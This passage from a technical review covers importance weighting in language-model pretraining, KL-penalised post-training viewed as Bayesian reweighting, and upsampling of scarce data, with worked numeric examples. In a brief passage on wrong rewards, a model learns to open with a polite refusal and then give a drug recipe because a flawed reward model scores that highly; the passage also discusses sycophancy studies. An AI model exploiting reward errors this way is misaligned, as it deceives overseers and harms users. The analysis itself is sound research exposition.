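$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = 0.005 \times 180^2 + 0.995 \times 0.1005^2 = 162 + 0.01 = 162.01$$

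Its inverse is 0.0062, so the effective sample is about 0.6% of the corpus, or 62 billion tokens.

For a 10% target, the weight on chat is 0.1/0.005 = 20 and the weight on the rest is 0.9/0.995 ≈ 0.9045:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = 0.005 \times 20^2 + 0.995 \times 0.9045^2 = 2 + 0.81 = 2.81$$

This leaves about 36% of the corpus, or 3.6 trillion tokens. Other targets work the same way:

| Target share of chat | Weight on chat | Weight on the rest | Average squared weight | Effective sample |
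|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.905 | 2.81 | 36% |
| 25% | 50 | 0.754 | 13.1 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.503 | 50.3 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 180 | 0.101 | 162 | 0.6% |

Doubling the share of chat from 0.5% to 1% barely reduces the effective sample size, but beyond about 25%, each further doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter. Weighting the corpus to look like deployment therefore gives up nearly all the statistical benefit of the 9.95 trillion tokens that aren't chat. This is one reason to train on the general mix first and move to a more selective mix later, as developers do in midtraining.

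These percentages are approximate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to its original definition, the number of samples from the target that would give an estimate of equal variance. Deriving the formula from that definition takes several approximations, and the result doesn't depend on which quantity is being estimated. In the chat example, 62 billion applies to the average loss over the whole target mix. For the loss on chat alone, the figure would be 50 billion tokens whatever the weights, since every chat token has the same weight. The formula also assumes independent examples, but neighbouring tokens in a document are strongly dependent.

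Elvira and colleagues point out another flaw in the effective sample size formula that matters for pretraining. If a developer resamples the data in proportion to the weights and then weights every draw equally, the formula returns the full n, even if all the draws are copies of one example. For instance, a developer could make a 10-trillion-token training run 90% chat by repeating the 50 billion chat tokens 180 times. The formula would give an effective sample of 10 trillion tokens, although the run contains no new chat text.

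Most developers change how often they sample a source instead of multiplying its loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, and there the methods differ greatly. A batch of 1,000 sequences from the example corpus would contain about 5 chat sequences, and with a weight of 180 those 5 would supply 90% of the weight in the batch. By chance, some batches would contain 2 and others 9. Sampling in proportion to the target puts about 900 chat sequences in every batch, which makes the updates far steadier.

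Li and colleagues saw this in machine translation from English into Czech, which had plentiful data, and Romanian, which had little. The gradient's size varied more between batches with weighted losses (a variance of 2.25) than with weighted sampling (0.62). Models trained with weighted sampling also learned Romanian faster, though they were more prone to overfitting at high sampling rates. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

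Some methods reduce noise by correcting less. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power, where an exponent of 1 gives the full correction and 0 gives none. In the chat example, an exponent of one half gives an actual share of about 17.5%, compared with the 90% target, and an effective sample of about 15% of the original size. Another common method caps the largest weights. In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Grouping the examples by weight and giving each example its group's average weight worked better than using the raw weights.

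That last result favours coarse weights on text as well. A weight for each document would also correct for features that have no bearing on the right answer, such as the date or the markup, and each of these corrections would multiply the error. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates the effect for a simple model, in which each irrelevant feature that shifts by an amount τ multiplies the main term of the error by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such features with τ = 0.9 would multiply it by about 11 without improving the predictions.

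### Why weights fade in deep networks

Even weights that are correct and not too noisy may have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data, far more than usual.

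Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share of images assigned to each class. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

The effect of importance weights also faded during training on text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model called paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes on such a task, so in ordinary use the weights would still have had an effect.

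The explanation lies in what happens after a network has classified every training example correctly. It can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Let z be the margin, a measure of how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large z, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight w changes it to

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log w)}$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. That reduction is large when typical margins are around 5, but it hardly matters once they reach 1,000. In the simplest linear case, training approaches the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. That boundary depends only on where the nearest examples lie, so counting one of them 256 times doesn't move it.

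Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, therefore blamed the exponential tail of the loss and not the size of the network. They replaced it with a loss that falls off as a power of the margin, $1/z^{\alpha}$. The weight then acts differently:

$$\frac{w}{z^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\left(z / w^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, an example with a weight of 256 needs 256 times the margin of an ordinary one to reach the same loss. That ratio holds however large the margins grow, so the weights keep their effect.

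For a linear classifier and two clusters of unequal size, Wang and colleagues proved that the widest-gap boundary has a test error of at least one eighth. Under the same conditions, a loss they proposed brought the error close to zero in large samples. It worked best when the weights were roughly the cube of the importance weights. In experiments with neural networks on images, its accuracy was up to 9% higher than that of weighted cross-entropy. Pretraining uses cross-entropy because a model minimizes it by predicting the true frequencies of the next token, and a developer who switched to the new loss would lose that property.

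Regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions, is another partial remedy. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of the importance weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But the strength of the penalty affects how much the weights count, and there is no obvious way to choose that strength. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that a broad family of reweighting methods ends up close to unweighted training in models with more parameters than they need. This remained true when they added a penalty too weak to have much effect on the fit to the training data.

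In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect on how often the network chose the other. Removing an example can move the decision boundary because a different example may then be nearest to it. Adding a new example can also move the boundary, but adding a copy of an existing one can't. By this reasoning, adding new conversations to a corpus could have a lasting effect where repeating existing ones does not.

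### Text read once and text read many times

According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), most language model pretraining assumes a single pass over the corpus. Each batch is then new to the model, which has had no chance to memorise it, so the loss on that batch in effect measures how well the model predicts unseen text.

That loss can't approach zero, either. A photograph in the experiment by Byrd and Lipton has one correct label, but the same opening words can have several continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, makes the consequence visible by grouping the corpus by distinct contexts. Let $\pi_j$ be the frequency of context j, $\hat{p}_j$ the distribution of tokens that follow it, and $q_j$ the model's prediction:

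$$L = \sum_j \pi_j \Big[ H(\hat{p}_j) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p}_j \,\|\, q_j) \Big]$$

H is the entropy, the part of the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. Importance weights on contexts change only the frequencies $\pi_j$. If the model could match every $\hat{p}_j$ exactly, as in Shimodaira's well-specified case, all the divergences would be zero and the frequencies would not affect the solution. When the model can't match them all, the frequencies determine where it makes its errors.

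Current models have not yet reached the lowest achievable loss, since the loss of OpenAI's base models on held-out code was still dropping quickly in 2026. So for text that a model reads about once, the fading effect of importance weights that Byrd and Lipton observed is probably not a serious concern, and the weights on different sources should still matter at the end of training.

It is less certain how much importance weights matter. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested them in pretraining on synthetic tasks. The weights made training behave roughly as if the tasks had been spread evenly over their range. This helped a little on one family of tasks when the distribution shift was large, but had a practically negligible effect on another. The synthetic tasks are very different from web text, but the result fits the theory that a flexible model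 gains little from weights.

The worry applies again when a model is trained on the same text many times. Short openings recur throughout a corpus with different continuations, but a context of several thousand tokens usually occurs only once, so it has one next token. A model trained on the document enough times can memorise that token, just as an image classifier can memorise a label.

A large importance weight has almost no influence on training once the model has memorised the example. With cross-entropy, the update to a token's score is proportional to the token's weight times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a chat token has a weight of 180. When p is 0.1, the update is proportional to 180 × 0.9 = 162. Once the model has memorised the conversation and p is 0.9999, that figure falls to 180 × 0.0001 = 0.018. For a web token with p = 0.1 and a weight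 of only 0.1, it is 0.09, five times as large.

The 90% target in the chat example requires 180 passes through the same conversations, and for BERT the weights stopped mattering after about a hundred. To reach 90% without repetition, the developer would need 9 trillion tokens of distinct chat. The 10% target requires 20 passes. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that small models could reuse scarce data in a mixture 15 to 20 times before repetition did more harm than good, so the 10% target is close to the limit.

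### Weights on prompts, sources and responses

None of these remedies helps if the corpus has the wrong responses. Suppose the weights on prompts are exact, the sample is unlimited and the model can represent anything. Applying w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) to the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell] = \sum_x Q(x) \Big[ H\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

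P(x) cancels, so the prompts are weighted by their deployment frequencies, but Q(y | x) doesn't appear in the loss. The loss is still lowest when $p_\theta(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$, which is why a weight of 100 on the ibuprofen question left the proportions of its replies unchanged.

Weighting by source is less limited, because sources differ in their style of response as well as their prompts. Suppose that in the same example the 30 reassuring replies come from forums and the 10 that ask about the tablets come from pharmacists' pages. If pharmacists' pages have 20 times the weight of forums, the weighted counts become 30 and 200. The model then asks about the tablets 87% of the time when given the bare question.

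This works because the bare question doesn't indicate its source, and the importance weights change the probability the model gives each source. They don't change the replies within each source, so if the prompt looks like a forum thread, the model will still continue it with "you'll be fine". Upweighting chat logs likewise makes their replies more likely, whether or not those replies are good.

To change the responses within a source, the weight has to depend on y too. Suppose a good assistant should ask about the tablets 95% of the time. Of the 40 replies, 25% ask, so each of those gets a weight of 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, and each of the others gets 0.05/0.75 ≈ 0.067. The average squared weight is about 3.6, so the 40 replies are worth about 11 equally weighted ones. That loss is tolerable, but it grows quickly as good replies become rarer. If only one reply in a thousand asks about the tablets,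 its weight is 950, and a thousand replies are worth about one. If no reply asks, reweighting can't help because there is no example to give more weight to.

Such weights also require someone to decide which replies are good, a judgement that post-training supplies in the form of a reward.

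## Post-training as a reweighting of the base model's answers

In reinforcement learning, each response y to a prompt x receives a score r(x, y), called the reward. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result is the original distribution over answers with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward.

### The penalty and its optimum

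Let π₀(y | x) be the probability the starting model gives a response, and π(y | x) the probability after training. The starting model has usually had some supervised fine-tuning already, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but it is simplest to begin with the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, so training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

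The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from 2% to 74%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 3.6, so with β = 0.25 the penalty subtracts 0.9 units of reward each time the model gives that answer.

Without a KL penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward were perfect. In practice, this collapse onto one answer shows up as repetitive and less fluent text.

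To find the optimum, define a new distribution by multiplying each of the starting probabilities by exp(r/β) and dividing by their sum, Z:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels π₀:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

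The term with Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) plays the part of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This is easiest to see from the odds between two answers a and b:

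$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

Post-training changes the relative odds of two answers only if their rewards differ. If every answer has the same reward, the optimum is the base model's distribution. The model therefore keeps the habits it learned from its pretraining text wherever the reward doesn't distinguish between answers, and some failures of deployed models look like a return to those habits.

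The comparison with Bayes' rule is limited because a reward isn't an observation about the world, and the developer chooses β, which sets how much the "evidence" counts. Korbak and colleagues also mention that in earlier experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which their account doesn't explain. But the Bayesian view is useful for distinguishing a developer's choice of the wrong target π* from a failure to reach the right one.

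### Refusing a dangerous request

Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine. The developer sets β = 0.25 and gives a reward of 1 for refusing, −1 for complying and 0 for drifting off topic. Two base models differ only in how often they give each answer before training:

| Answer | Reward | exp(r/β) | Model A, before | Model A, optimum | Model B, before | Model B, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
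| Refuses | 1 | 54.6 | 2% | 74% | 20% | 97% |
| Complies | −1 | 0.018 | 60% | 0.7% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Drifts off topic | 0 | 1 | 38% | 26% | 30% | 3% |

For model A, the three products are 0.02 × 54.6 = 1.092, 0.60 × 0.018 = 0.011 and 0.38 × 1 = 0.38. They add up to 1.483, and dividing each product by that sum gives the optimum.

Model A still drifts off topic a quarter of the time, although refusing has a higher reward. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer. Refusing has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.90, since model A now refuses much more often than before. Drifting off topic has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.10, since it has become rarer. Both differences are about 0.10, so moving more probability to refusals wouldn't help.

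Under the same reward, model B complies about a ninth as often as model A. This is the simplest argument for changing the pretraining corpus, because identical post-training gives a better result when it starts from a better prior. But the developer could get the same 97% from model A by lowering β to about 0.15, so the advantage of the better prior depends on the penalty being strong enough to preserve it.

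*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes a similar point about rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reach 90% correct answers at the optimum, β has to be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it is right half the time. Comparing two base models at the same β therefore confounds the quality of the base model with the strictness of the target.

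Training can also favour a mediocre answer over a better one that is very rare in the base model. If the base model refuses once in 100,000 times, complies 60% of the time and goes off topic the rest of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 goes off topic 97% of the time and refuses only 0.13% of the time. Training would remove most of the dangerous answers, but mainly by teaching the model to change the subject rather than refuse.

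### Weighted text with the same optimum

A developer could reach the same optimum without reinforcement learning. Take prompts with responses drawn from π₀, give each pair a weight of exp(r/β), and train the model p_θ by ordinary maximum likelihood. With unlimited data, the quantity to maximise for each prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = -Z(x)\Big[H(\pi^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,p_\theta)\Big]$$

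The entropy H(π*) is fixed, so the best model is again p_θ = π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) sets out this equivalence between weighted likelihood and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Given unlimited data and capacity and a correct reward, both methods lead to the intended model. A wrong reward would give both the same wrong target.

These are importance weights that depend on the response. If the base model matches its corpus exactly, one could apply the weights to the corpus and train a new model on it from scratch. Experiments that build preferences into pretraining use this idea.

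The factor Z(x) is larger for prompts where the base model already gives many good answers, so those prompts count more. In the example, Z(x) is 1.5 for model A and 11.2 for model B. This weighting matters only if the model being trained can't fit every prompt, in which case it will favour the prompts that the base model already answered well.

The two methods also give different results when the model's capacity is limited, because they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Maximum likelihood minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|p_\theta)$, which is large if the model leaves out an answer that π* contains. Reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which is large if the model gives an answer that π* makes unlikely.

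Dymetman shows the effect in an experiment small enough to compute exactly. There are 27 sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't match the last symbol to the first in general. The ideal distribution spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. Fitting the model to this distribution by maximum likelihood preserves some of the variety, but only about 39% of the model's sequences are correct, hardly better than the base model's 35%. After reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, almost all of the model's sequences are correct, because it produces the same correct sequence 97% of the time.

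Fan found that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed the last two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in almost exactly the same direction when the sampled answers stayed close to the starting model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The directions of GRPO and reward-weighted likelihood had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean identical directions, so methods with the same optimum can take different steps towards it.

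In a separate test with 256 mathematics problems, the base model solved 83. After training, it solved 106 with a form of reward-weighted training, 100 with supervised fine-tuning on answers, and 97 with GRPO. The differences between the trained models are too small to rank the methods.

### Limited data and missing answers

Finite data is a much bigger problem when good answers are rare. With the weights in the refusal example, 1,000 answers sampled from model A are equivalent to about 37 equally weighted ones, while 1,000 from model B are equivalent to about 211. The estimate for model A depends almost entirely on around 20 refusals, which may all have similar wording.

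If π₀(y | x) is zero, π*(y | x) is also zero, however large the reward. Language models rarely give any sequence a probability of exactly zero, but training can't reward an answer that never appears in its samples. With 16 samples per prompt, a refusal that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear for about one prompt in 6,250.

Rewards can only help with abilities that show up in the model's sampled answers. *ExTra* (2026) proves that GRPO gets no learning signal from the reward when every answer in a group has the same score. Only the KL penalty then has an effect, and it pulls the model back to its starting point. In one of Fan's runs, 99.2% of groups gave no signal, and a program could extract an answer from only 0.6% of the responses. Fan then turned off the model's separate reasoning mode and doubled the length limit to 2,048 tokens, and the share of groups without a signal fell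 to 60%. Both runs started from the same weights, so the problem in the first was probably that most responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning can supply the missing answers. A few thousand demonstrations of refusals turn a model like A into one more like B, which reinforcement learning can then train further. Fan explains in this way why so many training recipes begin with a short supervised stage. A network also shares its parameters between prompts, so learning refusals for one drug may make refusals for another more likely. The formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

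Reinforcement learning has a further advantage over training on a fixed dataset because it samples from the model being trained. Early in training, about 20 of every 1,000 answers from model A are refusals, rising to about 740 near the optimum. A fixed set of 1,000 answers from the base model would contain only about 20 refusals throughout. Sampling also exposes the model to its own mistakes.

### Wrong rewards and early stopping

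The exponential amplifies errors in the reward. Suppose one in every thousand of model A's answers opens with a polite refusal and then gives the recipe anyway, and the reward model mistakenly scores such answers at 2. Their weight is exp(8), or about 2,981, so they make up 67% of all answers at the optimum. A fixed corpus limits the damage to errors it already contains, whereas a model that keeps sampling can find new ones and repeat them.

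The penalty offers some protection. If the same kind of answer had started at one in a billion, its share of the optimum would still be negligible. But the penalty applies to good and bad departures from the base model alike. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in experiments by Gao and colleagues, an explicit penalty let models gain more of the imperfect reward for the same KL divergence, but no more of the true reward.

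Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses the identity for J to show that a model π falls short of the best achievable score by β times its divergence from π*. Ettinger and colleagues found that the KL divergence of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from its starting point grew gradually during reinforcement learning, while the reward rose steadily. This divergence doesn't measure how far the model still was from the optimum.

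Stopping early makes the starting point matter more. If the model stores one adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way, the initial push on an answer's score is

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Model A's average is −0.58, so the push is 0.02 × 1.58 = 0.03 for refusing and 0.38 × 0.58 = 0.22 for drifting off topic. At first, training therefore mostly teaches model A to evade the question. For model B, the figures are 0.26 for refusing and 0.09 for drifting off topic, so it moves towards refusals from the beginning.

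Instead of using an explicit penalty, developers often stop training when the KL divergence reaches a limit, which also keeps the model close to the base model. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result still holds with this method. Training could stop at a point such as the one where A mostly changes the subject, and there may be no β for which the formula gives that behaviour.

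### Weak penalties in reasoning training

Much recent training for mathematics and code uses little or no KL penalty. The training objective in *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe, has no KL term. *Magistral* (2025) removed the term because the model moved far from its starting point regardless, and keeping a copy of the old model for comparison used extra computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. Weak penalties also appear outside ability training. *Euston* (2026), a project to reduce sycophancy in mathematics, set β to 0.001.

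Algorithms scale rewards differently, so their values of β aren't strictly comparable. But with a β of 0.001 in the refusal example, both base models would refuse practically every time at the optimum. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest in their original proportions. If β is exactly zero, any mixture of correct answers is equally good, and which one a model ends up with depends on how training goes. A better prior could still speed up learning, but the formula no longer guarantees that its effect will last.

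Reports of what happens without the penalty conflict:

- In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learning to write database queries lost most of its variety within 40 steps, with its entropy falling from about 0.40 to 0.10. A small penalty that faded to zero by step 80 prevented this, and accuracy kept improving for longer.
- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term compared the model with the recent version that had produced the samples, so the result says little about keeping a model close to its base.
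- *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable effect on training.

Even under a strong penalty, the trained model can lose some of the base model's answers. The divergence is an average over the trained model's answers, so dropping an answer altogether adds little to it. If an answer had a probability of 10%, spreading that probability proportionally over the others adds only −log 0.9 = 0.105 to the divergence. *ARMOR* (2026) found that, after 100 steps of training, raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalised direction but did much less to reduce the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the model stops giving answers it used to give.

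### Whether post-training creates new behaviour

If post-training only reweights the base model's answers, the trained model's answers should already be present in the base model's samples. Dymetman cites several studies of reasoning models that support this. Rewarding correct answers in training makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but when both models get many attempts per problem, the trained model sometimes solves fewer problems than its base model.

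In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network to study sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck in a loop). For each behaviour, they picked out the few dozen internal units whose activity best predicted it, then found the main directions in which that activity varied. They call the effect of training reweighting if those directions stay in place and only the model's use of them changes, and rewriting if the directions themselves move.

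They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with a loss derived from the formula for π*. An overlap of 1 means that the directions are unchanged:

| Training | Mean overlap with the base model | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.745 | 25.1° |
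| DPO from the base model | 0.939 | 7.6° |

Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning didn't restore the original directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite behaviour, while reward optimisation mainly reweights it.

The evidence for that contrast is weak, because DPO barely changed the behaviour. After DPO, the models trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.370 and 0.474 on the paper's two measures of sycophancy, and those trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.342 and 0.436. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.886 and 0.646 against 0.442 and 0.330. A method that has little effect on behaviour will naturally leave most of the underlying structure unchanged. A fairer test would compare the two methods after they had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

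The experiment also didn't include any reinforcement learning in which the model sampled its own answers during training. "Rewriting" may be too strong a word even for supervised fine-tuning, because in the fine-tuned models the base model's directions were still 81% to 97% as good as the new ones at separating sycophantic answers from others.

If the base model gives every answer some probability, one can describe any trained model as a reweighting of it, even one whose internal structure has changed completely. The important factor in practice is how rare the answer was before training. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 99%. The chance of completing the whole task then rises from about one in 10³⁰ to 37%. At each step, training modestly reweights a choice the base model already made half the time, but no realistic amount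 of sampling from the base model would have completed the task.

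## Upsampling scarce data during pretraining

When a base model produces a good answer so rarely that post-training would almost never reward it, a developer can try to make the answer more common before post-training begins. The developer usually does this by upsampling, which means training the model on a kind of text more often than it occurs in the corpus. The developer must decide what share of the training data the scarce text should make up, how many times it can repeat, and when in the run it should appear.

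### Sampling rates and single documents

Most developers set one sampling rate per source. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey, write the training distribution as

$$P_k = \sum_i k_i P_i, \qquad \sum_i k_i = 1$$

where $P_i$ is the text of source i and $k_i$ is the chance of drawing from it. Setting each $k_i$ in proportion to the source's size is the cheapest rule, and it keeps any one source from repeating much more than the others. Equal weights would make small sources repeat many times. A common compromise raises each source's natural share $p_i$ to a power:

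$$k_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The "temperature" τ is 1 for proportional sampling, and larger values move the mix towards equal shares. Well-known multilingual models have used values from 1.43 to 3.33. In a corpus of two languages, a language with 1% of the text would get about 4% of the training at τ = 1.43 and 20% at τ = 3.33. Another rule, UniMax, divides training evenly between sources but caps how often any of them can repeat.

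Suppose a run of T tokens gives a share δ to a dataset of |D| tokens. The number of passes through that dataset is

$$E = \frac{T\,\delta}{|D|}$$

In the earlier example of a 10-trillion-token corpus that is 0.5% chat, a 10% target gives E = 20, the same as the importance weight. The two are equal whenever the run is as long as the corpus, because the weight is δ divided by the natural share, |D|/T.

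The formula also explains why mixtures that work in small trials often fail in the full run, because E grows with T. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mix of web text and 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. A trial with one sixteenth of the tokens gave a web share that was off by 0.85, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The articles hardly repeated in such a short run, so a mix made up almost entirely of them looked best. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth of its size, which leaves E unchanged, the error fell to 0.10. They judged each mix only by its loss on Wikipedia text, not by anything else a model needs.

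Developers can also select individual documents. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks a pool of more than 10 billion documents using a scoring function learned from benchmark examples. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranks documents higher if they strongly activate the same neurons in an existing model as the target examples do. This improved results on six benchmarks by an average of 4.9% over random selection, which is an easy baseline to beat. Like reweighting, both methods can only use text already in the corpus.

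### How often text can repeat

When a developer repeats a whole corpus, up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text. The figure of 15 to 20 passes that Sedova and colleagues found for scarce data in a mixture comes from more than 2,000 training runs. It is higher because the rest of the mixture keeps supplying new tokens. They estimate what repeated data is worth with the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = |D|\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

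The constant $r_1$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If it were 15, five passes would be worth 4.5 datasets of new text, 20 passes would be worth 11.8, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16. The expression doesn't account for harm from memorisation, which eventually made the loss on unseen text from the scarce domain rise again.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of repetitions was much lower, about five for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. If five is the limit, the chat share in the earlier example could rise only to 2.5% without new data.

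Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues tried at most seven passes, and their scarce data made up 2.5% to 10% of the run even when the model read it only once, so each extra pass displaced a lot of web text. But within that range, the best number of passes hardly depended on the amount of scarce data (a correlation of 0.018). It depended mostly on how predictable the domain was, with fewer passes working best for domains with higher loss (a correlation of −0.944). Neither group used dialogue as the scarce data, so it is unclear which limit would apply to chat.

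The two groups also seem to disagree about model size, but its effect depends on the number of training tokens. When that number is fixed, larger models overfit sooner. When it grows with the model, as it usually does in practice, Li and colleagues found that larger models could use slightly more repetition.

Loosening a quality filter sometimes works better than repeating the same data. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of web pages by quality, which contained only 26 million tokens, with the larger and slightly worse set between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion tokens of training, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the small set and 2.33 with the larger one. The other alternative to repetition is to have a model write more text of the scarce kind.

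### Mixing scarce data in from the start

Developers often reserve a small specialised dataset for fine-tuning. In 2026, researchers at a company that sells data curation tested whether developers should also mix it into the pretraining data, an approach they called specialized pretraining. They had about 300 million tokens each of symbolic music, mathematical proofs and chemistry. They pretrained models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from one of the three datasets. At 5%, the model made 33 passes through that dataset. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised dataset until its loss on held-out text stopped falling.

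| Dataset | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small, but loss falls so slowly late in pretraining that matching them by training longer would take a lot of computation. On multiple-choice tests, the gains reached six points in mathematics and four in music theory. In a separate experiment on translation into Japanese, early exposure helped more when the general corpus contained less Japanese. That suggests early exposure would lower loss by less for ordinary chat questions, which already resemble much of the web.

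The researchers also fitted a law for overfitting:

$$L_{\mathrm{test}}(T,\delta) = \underbrace{A\,T^{\,b(\delta)} + C(\delta)}_{\text{training loss}} + \underbrace{G(\delta)\,T^{\,g(\delta)}}_{\text{gap between training and test loss}}$$

The exponent b is negative, so the training loss keeps falling. The exponent g is positive but below 1, so the gap keeps growing, but at a slowing rate. They fitted the law to runs with shares of up to 5%, and it correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. By the formula for E, that is 23 passes, which is not far above the limit Sedova and colleagues found.

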